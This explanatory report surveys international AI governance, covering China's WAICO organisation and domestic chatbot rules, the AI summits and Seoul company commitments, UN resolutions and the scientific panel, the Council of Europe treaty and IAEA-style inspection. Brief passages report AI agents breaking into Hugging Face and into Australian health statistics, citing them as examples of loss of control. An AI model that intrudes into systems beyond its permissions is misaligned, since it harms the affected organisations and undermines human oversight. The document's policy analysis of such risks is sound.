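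China will probably have more influence over WAICO than its single vote gives it. It hosts the organisation, and few other members have advanced AI to supply. Members pay annual contributions based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that charges richer countries more. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from companies, individuals and outside governments. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's aims. Even so, a Chinese AI company could help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products.

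Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. That looks unlikely soon, because China is recruiting members by promising that joining would bring no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. The promise appears in a state television report carried by 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Any member that disliked a new rule could also leave after a year's notice.

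WAICO sits outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) pointed out. This is awkward for China, which had told the Security Council ten months earlier that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres didn't seem to mind, since he attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two organizations can work together, because WAICO's tasks include promoting convergence with the UN's process. This also gives China a useful way to influence that process. If WAICO's 38 members agree on a text in Shanghai, it will already have the support of about a fifth of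 the General Assembly when they take it to New York.

### The rules Beijing imposes at home

China has no single AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included one, but the plan for 2025 dropped it. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has worked with other ministries to issue narrower rules. These rules are binding, and officials can suspend a service that breaks them.

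| Chinese rules on | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion |
| "Deep synthesis", such as deepfakes | January 2023 | Label synthetic media that could mislead people |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Assess and register public services that can influence opinion |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks |

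The labelling rules also require online platforms to check for the hidden marks and warn users about suspected AI content. They took effect eleven months before the EU's similar duty began to apply to new systems.

For a chatbot, the security assessment matters most. A 2024 technical document, since made a national standard, describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and checks a random sample of 1,000 answers, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

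Eight of the 31 risks are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, theft of business secrets, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers. Biological weapons have no category of their own. A model could therefore do well on the listed risks and still pose the dangers that California's SB 53 is mainly meant to address.

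The rules on generative AI also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. If a company in Shanghai trains a model that gives real help with steps towards a biological weapon, it must assess and register the model before putting it in a public chatbot at home. These rules do not stop the company from training the model, letting its own engineers use it or selling access abroad.

Officials deliberately added that exemption. Their first draft, in April 2023, covered the development of public AI products as well as their use, required AI output to be "true and accurate" and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version, in July, exempted research and internal use, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the retraining deadline. Beijing was also worried about holding back its industry,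 so it loosened the rules on development but kept control of what the public reads.

### Do binding rules hold Chinese developers back?

In effect, China requires official approval before a company launches a chatbot for the public. Trump's June order disclaims any such requirement. Chinese companies have operated under these rules for more than three years and remain within months of the leading American ones, so a country can evidently require approval before launch and stay close to the frontier.

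China's rules are a poor explanation for why it hasn't caught up completely, because they don't restrict training or research. A shortage of chips does slow training, and Li Qiang named it as a bottleneck in his 2025 speech. It is still possible, as opponents of regulation can argue, that China might have closed the gap without its rules.

The Chinese case supports the earlier estimate that a short wait before release does a country little harm. It does not show how much China would lose under stricter rules that apply inside the laboratory, such as requirements to protect model weights from theft, report accidents during testing, or stop training at a certain level of danger.

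### Chips, influence or fear?

Access to chips is one likely motive for China's diplomacy. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard" and "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS took both phrases as references to American export controls. If other governments come to see the controls as an attack on development, the controls will do more harm to Washington's diplomatic relations. But WAICO can do little to get China the chips themselves, because the countries that dominate advanced chipmaking and its equipment have not joined.

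WAICO is well suited to winning China influence and customers. In the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *WAICO* (2026) says openly that the organisation will give Chinese technologies "an institutional platform" in the Global South (mainly developing countries). CSIS expects international standards agreed by consensus to dilute American influence, though it calls the results of China's earlier work in standards bodies mixed. The trade publication Developing Telecoms notes that WAICO will give China a forum for shaping standards, even though China insists it will not lead the organisation. In an analysis published by the think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová cautions against treating WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms, since Chinese officials talk more about development. The two aims fit together well, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems is likely to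 find Chinese standards convenient.

China also says it fears losing control of AI, and there is no good reason to dismiss this. The ruling party already tests chatbots' answers for political loyalty, so it has an obvious interest in AI it can control. Ma called "security and controllability" a bottom line, and official Chinese guidance on AI safety has listed loss of control among the risks since 2024. It is unclear whether the fear is strong enough to make Beijing accept limits that foreigners can check.

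China's international commitments on AI so far neither cap the capability of its frontier models nor give outsiders the right to inspect them. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but not the models themselves. China also signed the non-binding statements of the AI summits at Bletchley and Paris, and has since made a narrow deal with the United States on AI incidents. The Chinese state does examine models before their public launch, but it is not accountable to anyone abroad for the results.

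This is surprising because a cap could erase the American lead, as in the earlier example of a treaty limit. A government that only wanted to catch up might be expected to propose one.

One explanation is that Beijing wants to go further than any cap would allow. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party's technology planners, who hope to close the gap with American companies and keep such systems under the Party's control. He points to a Beijing institute for general AI, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Johnson wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that is often hostile to Beijing. His view is at odds with Transformer's observation that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI, but both may be right, since a plan about spreading AI through the economy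 could leave AGI out while other programmes pursue it.

Inspection is the other likely obstacle. Washington could trust a cap only if inspectors checked Chinese data centres, and they might learn how many advanced chips China has and where it got them. For a country under export controls, revealing this could be a bigger sacrifice than accepting the cap. China can support global governance without giving up much as long as that means training courses and shared standards. Its sincerity will be easier to judge if someone offers it an agreement with inspections on both sides.

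### What developing countries gain and fear

Many developing countries have more immediate needs than a treaty on superintelligence. In 2025, Iraq spoke at the UN on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and asked for action on inequalities in computing infrastructure and technical skills. Xi's offer at the WAICO launch addressed both. According to BRICS Africa Channel, China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years and set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. It will also help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

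The training is modest, since 5,000 places spread over about 130 developing countries come to fewer than eight a year for each. The weather warnings could matter more, because a flood warning that arrives a few hours earlier saves lives whatever the supplier's motives. Chinese open-weight models are also useful because governments can run their own copies, which neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off.

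Membership also gives countries such as Kazakhstan and Kenya a vote in WAICO's Council, which they wouldn't get by buying an American AI package. CSIS found that many governments at the UN stressed their sovereignty and their right to shape the UN's scientific panel because they didn't want to be "norm-takers". So these governments can see the panels of independent experts that many Western governments prefer as another way of being left out.

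Working with China on AI carries risks, as does accepting rules written by a few rich countries. A country that joins a Chinese-led body may worry that Washington will treat it as having chosen a side. In its report, state television tried to calm this fear by promising that members could go on cooperating with others. Countries could also find depending on Chinese suppliers as uncomfortable as depending on American ones, particularly if they can't afford the data centres to run an open model themselves. And because Chinese developers train their models to pass political tests at home, a model that a Kenyan school downloads may be evasive about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square killings.

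WAICO does little about accidents. If an AI agent from Shanghai broke into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, the agreement would give Kenya a place to complain, but no right to see the developer's test records. Australia was in much the same position when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics.

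## What have summits, the United Nations and treaties achieved so far?

Since November 2023, governments have held four AI summits, adopted a series of UN resolutions, set up a scientific panel and opened a treaty for signature. These were chances to give countries such as Kenya and Australia a right to inspect foreign developers. Only the treaty can create new legal duties, and it lets each country decide how to apply them to private companies.

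### Four summits, from safety to "impact"

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and all 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was a diplomatic success, but neither country promised to do anything specific about the danger.

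| Summit | What governments agreed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared warning and a scientific report on the risks | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on common thresholds for severe risks | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Neither the United States nor China |

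None of these texts is binding. The Seoul statement came closest to setting a commitment that governments could fail to meet, and China did not sign it. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance used the summit to attack regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security.

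The United States was again among the signatories in New Delhi, where almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. Companies there promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises are useful, particularly to people who don't speak English, but neither addresses the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

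The summits have done more to improve governments' understanding of AI than to produce rules for it. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio assess the evidence on AI's risks. Around the same time, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test frontier models, and other countries followed. Governments now have people who can examine a model and understand the results, which few governments had in 2022. But the institutes can't order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. In 2025, the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and the British one replaced it with "security".

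### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. In Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, each setting thresholds beyond which the company considered a model's risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

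The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories. Mistral and Zhipu were among those missing from its list. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline, then missed its own date for the final version and published it in August. This is a poor record, because publishing a policy was the easiest part of what the companies had agreed to do. Most of the companies with the strongest models at the time had published one.

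The promise to stop has fared worse. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, but in April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing would help nobody if others carried on.

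Both companies have a point, since a careful developer that falls far behind may have little influence over what the others build. But a promise that lapses when a rival misbehaves can do little to reduce the pressure to race. As in the stag hunt, each company is willing to be careful only while it trusts the others.

No one is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had honoured them. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for publishing safety information after each release, so the two sides could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

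The commitments were probably more useful as a model for legislators. California's SB 53 has since made such frameworks enforceable. Companies covered by the law can still rewrite their frameworks, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they can't quietly ignore the current version.

### What the UN agreed in 2024

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, without a vote. It called on countries to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution isn't binding and lets each government judge its own systems, so a state that uses facial recognition to track dissidents is unlikely to conclude that it must stop.

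China sponsored the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024, also without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the text, and the United States supported it. The resolution urged richer countries to help poorer ones acquire AI skills and infrastructure, but did not oblige any country to pay for infrastructure such as data centres. Algeria's foreign minister later told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

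In September 2024, an advisory body of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body reviewed seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles, and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. To give those countries a say, it recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. CSIS notes that the panel would resemble the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation.

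The advisers also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one for now. They thought governments might need such an agency if the risks became more serious. UN members accepted the advisers' more modest proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology.

### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

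Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations to set up the two bodies, and the Assembly approved them by consensus in August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass. That same morning, it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

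The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They write an annual assessment of existing research, plus shorter briefs when needed. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

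The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the experts. The US delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

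Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. A weakness in the panel's design is that experts can promise to act independently, but some will come from countries where contradicting the government is dangerous. Britain asked the panel to publish its working methods, including how it would handle disagreements. This is sensible, because readers could then see whether a conclusion was weak because the evidence was weak or because the experts had to compromise.

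The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there on AI's risks and benefits, and Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network for building skills and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) regard this work as part of a growing convergence around human rights. However, they belong to an advocacy group that had itself proposed such a panel, and pledges and networks do not create enforceable rights. The fund could make a practical difference, but only if governments or companies put money into it.

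The panel has since shown that it can work faster than its annual reporting schedule. In September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel published a brief explaining how they did it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The brief gave governments that had no contact with OpenAI an account by scientists outside the company. The panel still depends on what companies disclose because it can't demand their records.

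### The Security Council hears about loss of control

The Security Council can bind every UN member, so its interest in AI matters more than another declaration. Britain convened its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held a third in September 2025. At the end of 2025, four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center notes that the statement took no position on governance, and thinks this left room for the Council to follow the issue without a dispute over who should regulate AI.

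On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that people could lose control of it. Several members had seen over the summer what losing control might look like. The Hugging Face intrusion alone involved about 17,600 actions by AI agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

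France argued that frontier AI belongs on the UN Security Council's agenda because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This matters legally because the Council can impose duties only when it finds a threat to international peace.

The invited speakers asked for more than most governments did. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and quick, accurate reporting when they go wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check each other's compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger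 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. He said the companies had promised to slow down if they could, and argued that they can. He is right that nobody forces a company to train a more dangerous model, but a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival, which is why Altman and Amodei were asking governments for common rules. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" can't make the most important decisions.

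The Security Council's permanent members disagreed widely about how to govern AI. France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign minister said people would enjoy AI's full benefits only once proper regulation was in place, though his government has no AI bill. China spoke generally about balancing development and security. The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls (Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese).

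The meeting was a briefing, with no resolution to vote on. A binding resolution would have to get past an American veto and probably a Russian one. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons would have the best chance, because the Council could extend its 2004 decision on such weapons to AI without creating a new authority.

### Recorded votes replace consensus

Since 2024, the United States has moved from sponsoring UN texts on AI to opposing them.

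| General Assembly text | Date | Result | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | No vote | Sponsor |
| Help for developing countries | July 2024 | No vote | Supported |
| Military AI | December 2024 | Adopted by vote | In favour |
| Panel and dialogue | August 2025 | No vote | Did not block it |
| Military AI, new text | Late 2025 | Adopted by vote | Against |
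| AI in nuclear command systems | Late 2025 | 118 to 9 | Against |
| Members of the panel | February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against |
| Russian draft on the panel and dialogue | November 2026 | 79 to 57, in committee | Against |

American diplomats feared that the 2025 resolution on military AI might lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it. France usually supports international AI rules, but the United Nations vote record shows that it voted with the United States and Russia against a separate resolution on nuclear command systems. Countries with nuclear weapons have reason to be wary of other states commenting on how they control them.

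### Why the EU voted against a text that supports the UN

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft that backed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Most of the reasons the 57 countries gave for voting against it were not objections to global AI governance.

The draft's 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in civilian AI and called for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and protection of human rights. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). During the negotiations, other countries accused Russia of creating a parallel process, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue and giving too much weight to open-source technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his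 delegation had removed the most contentious passages, the legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported.

That wasn't enough for the EU. Ireland, speaking on its behalf, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. The United States had a more substantive objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists these explanations.

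Chumakov dismissed the procedural complaints as a cover. He said some countries didn't want to give priority to developing countries or admit that a few companies and states control too much of the technology. Rich countries may well dislike paying for technology transfer, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, few European governments are eager to support anything Russia sponsors. But the EU's procedural explanation is believable, because it had publicly welcomed the panel's establishment in February, together with Australia, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and others, before the same countries voted against the Russian text about it.

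Russia is an unlikely champion of global rules. Two months earlier, it had told the Security Council that states should decide their own controls on AI, which is close to the American view. Russia gives up little by supporting the UN's role in a discussion, as long as the discussion can't produce rules that bind it.

The other votes don't fit a simple division either. Mexico voted yes but urged countries to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate fully in the second dialogue.

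EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while both Russian outlets report 42. The UN's count should be more reliable, but EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade text from the same session, so it may have mixed up the two votes. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because abstentions don't count towards a majority in the Assembly. The 79 supporters made up 58% of those voting yes or no, but only 41% of the UN's members. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

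### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding, and countries outside Europe can join it.

A country that joins must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. It must assess and reduce the risks they pose to these, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions, and must have an effective way to complain. For example, if a public authority uses software to refuse someone a disability benefit, the applicant should be able to learn that the software played a part and contest the result.

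These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country chooses when it joins whether to apply the convention's duties directly or to deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. During the negotiations, the United States and some other countries wanted flexibility on companies, while the EU wanted stronger coverage. The compromise made it easier for more countries to sign, but it lets each country decide how to cover the most important AI developers.

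If the United States ratified the convention, it could decline to apply the duties directly to the imaginary San Francisco company and argue that existing law and the White House accord together counted as appropriate measures. Other members could question this when they reviewed its reports, but they couldn't fine the company or send inspectors. The convention has no court of its own, and members are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. It also exempts national defence.

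The United States signed the convention under President Biden, along with Britain, the EU and several others, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China took no part in the drafting. Signing shows an intention to join, but only ratification binds a country to carry out the treaty. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had none in its first year.

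Parliaments often take years to approve a treaty, so the slow start doesn't prove hostility. The United States has signed the convention but is unlikely to ratify it while Trump is president. The EU plans to apply the convention through its AI Act, so European companies would face few new duties. The convention could matter more in a country such as Japan, whose AI law has no penalties, if the government chose to apply the convention's duties to companies.

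### Attention has outgrown obligations

In September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI in the General Debate, the yearly session in which leaders address the UN General Assembly. Four years earlier, only five did. More delegations mentioned AI in 2026 than climate change or human rights, the Assembly's president said, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Just before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats.

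The figure of 128 exaggerates the demand for safety rules. Mentioning AI takes a president only one paragraph of a speech, and many of the 128 were more interested in public services and economic growth than in losing control of frontier models. The figure does show that a government proposing such rules no longer has to explain why the subject belongs at the UN.

International obligations have barely grown in comparison. In 2022, no international agreement required a frontier developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release, and neither the summits nor the UN has created such a duty since. Governments have also found it harder to agree as the subject has become more important. They adopted both general AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote, but in November 2026 they couldn't agree on a text that only supported bodies they had already created.

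A common definition of an AI incident, which Bengio requested, would be an easy next step because it wouldn't require any country to limit its developers. Governments could also write it into their own laws. At present, a break-in by an AI agent can count as a reportable incident in one country but not in another.

When the San Francisco company releases its model in March 2027, it will have legal duties in California and the EU. If it sells the same model in a country with no AI law, no agreement governments have reached at the summits or the UN will give that country's authorities the right to see the test results.

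## Which existing international bodies could serve as models for AI?

Governments already let international inspectors into nuclear plants and chemical factories, and accept outside checks on their airlines and banks. People who want similar oversight of AI often propose copying one of the bodies that run these checks. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, point out that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases before. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). But each existing body grew out of particular circumstances,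 only some of which apply to AI.

### Five jobs for an international body

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the work that needs doing and groups it into four possible institutions. The two schemes overlap on five jobs.

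A scientific body would get experts from many countries to agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A standard-setter would write common safety rules and help governments apply them. An inspectorate would check whether states or companies complied. A benefit-sharing body would give countries without frontier developers access to good models and help in building the skills to use them. A joint laboratory would pool money and researchers, either to make AI safer or to build the most advanced systems. Maas and Villalobos also include forums for political agreement, which the summits and the UN already provide, and bodies that handle emergencies.

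Governments give up much less by receiving a scientific report than by letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does several of these jobs, which helps explain why so many proposals refer to it and why people who call for "an IAEA for AI" can mean different things.

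### From the Baruch Plan to the nuclear agency

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every country benefit from nuclear energy, as Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* recounts. That June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Under his plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

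The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any inspections, and it wanted to keep its veto. Both sides had good reasons for their positions. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their bomb programme and open their territory while the Americans were still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed without being able to check what the Soviets were doing. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

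A treaty that froze AI development today would raise the same problem of who has to act first. If China had to open its data centres before the United States restricted its own strongest models, Beijing would probably react as Moscow did.

President Eisenhower made a much less ambitious proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He called for an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as electricity and medicine. The agency opened in 1957, during what Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls a tense phase of the Cold War.

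The superpowers supported the agency more out of self-interest than trust. By 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, so the American policy of keeping nuclear technology secret had failed. The United States wanted to sell reactors and win allies, and it preferred that buyers accept inspections. The Soviet Union first objected that reactors would spread bomb material, but it joined the talks, partly because it did not want the Americans to proceed without it. Both governments also came to fear that more countries would get the bomb, and the Soviets worried particularly about West Germany.

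Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency into its own weapons plants. The agency's inspections applied mainly to other countries, so both superpowers found them much easier to support than the Baruch Plan.

### The bargain behind the inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made inspections a legal duty for most countries. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five members allowed to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

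About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the explanation, since American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

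The agency's checks, called safeguards, work somewhat like an audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count, weigh and sample it, then compare the results with the records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify.

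The agency bases how often it inspects on an estimate of how much material a bomb needs. For highly enriched uranium, that estimate is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That would have been enough for about ten bombs if Iran had enriched it further.

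Safeguards long had a serious weakness, because inspectors mainly visited places that governments had declared. Iraq took advantage of this to run a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An additional agreement introduced in 1997 gives the agency more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

These powers are designed to detect whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. The agency has much less power to prevent accidents. It writes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators decide how to apply them, and the agency can't order a dangerous plant to close.

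### What happened in Iran

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the International Atomic Energy Agency "extraordinarily successful" at safeguards despite the failure in Iraq. They credit it with helping to reverse violations in several countries, though not in North Korea. Events in Iran have since shown the limits of inspection without reliable enforcement.

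Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes how the IAEA system initially worked in Iran. After a secret Iranian nuclear programme was revealed, the agency investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and the deal collapsed over the following years.

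Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency therefore can't establish what happened to the 440 kilograms. It also hasn't inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

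Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspections did not protect Iran's declared sites from attack, and a state asked to reveal its largest data centres could fear the same outcome. However, the attackers had their own intelligence on Iran's main sites, so refusing inspections would not necessarily have protected the sites either.

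The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April that the agreement among the major powers that produced the earlier sanctions "is gone", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. He expects the Security Council to decide case by case from now on.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This meant that a veto could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which weakened the restored sanctions. An AI agreement could borrow the procedure, but its effect would depend on how fully the major trading countries applied the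 sanctions.

### Could inspectors do this for AI?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's founders proposed an agency that would oversee any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models.

That is more power than the IAEA has. If the imaginary San Francisco company had a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, an inspectorate with the IAEA's powers might establish that nobody had stolen the weights, but it could not stop the company from releasing the model. OpenAI's proposed agency could block the release, which makes it closer to an international licensing body than to the IAEA.

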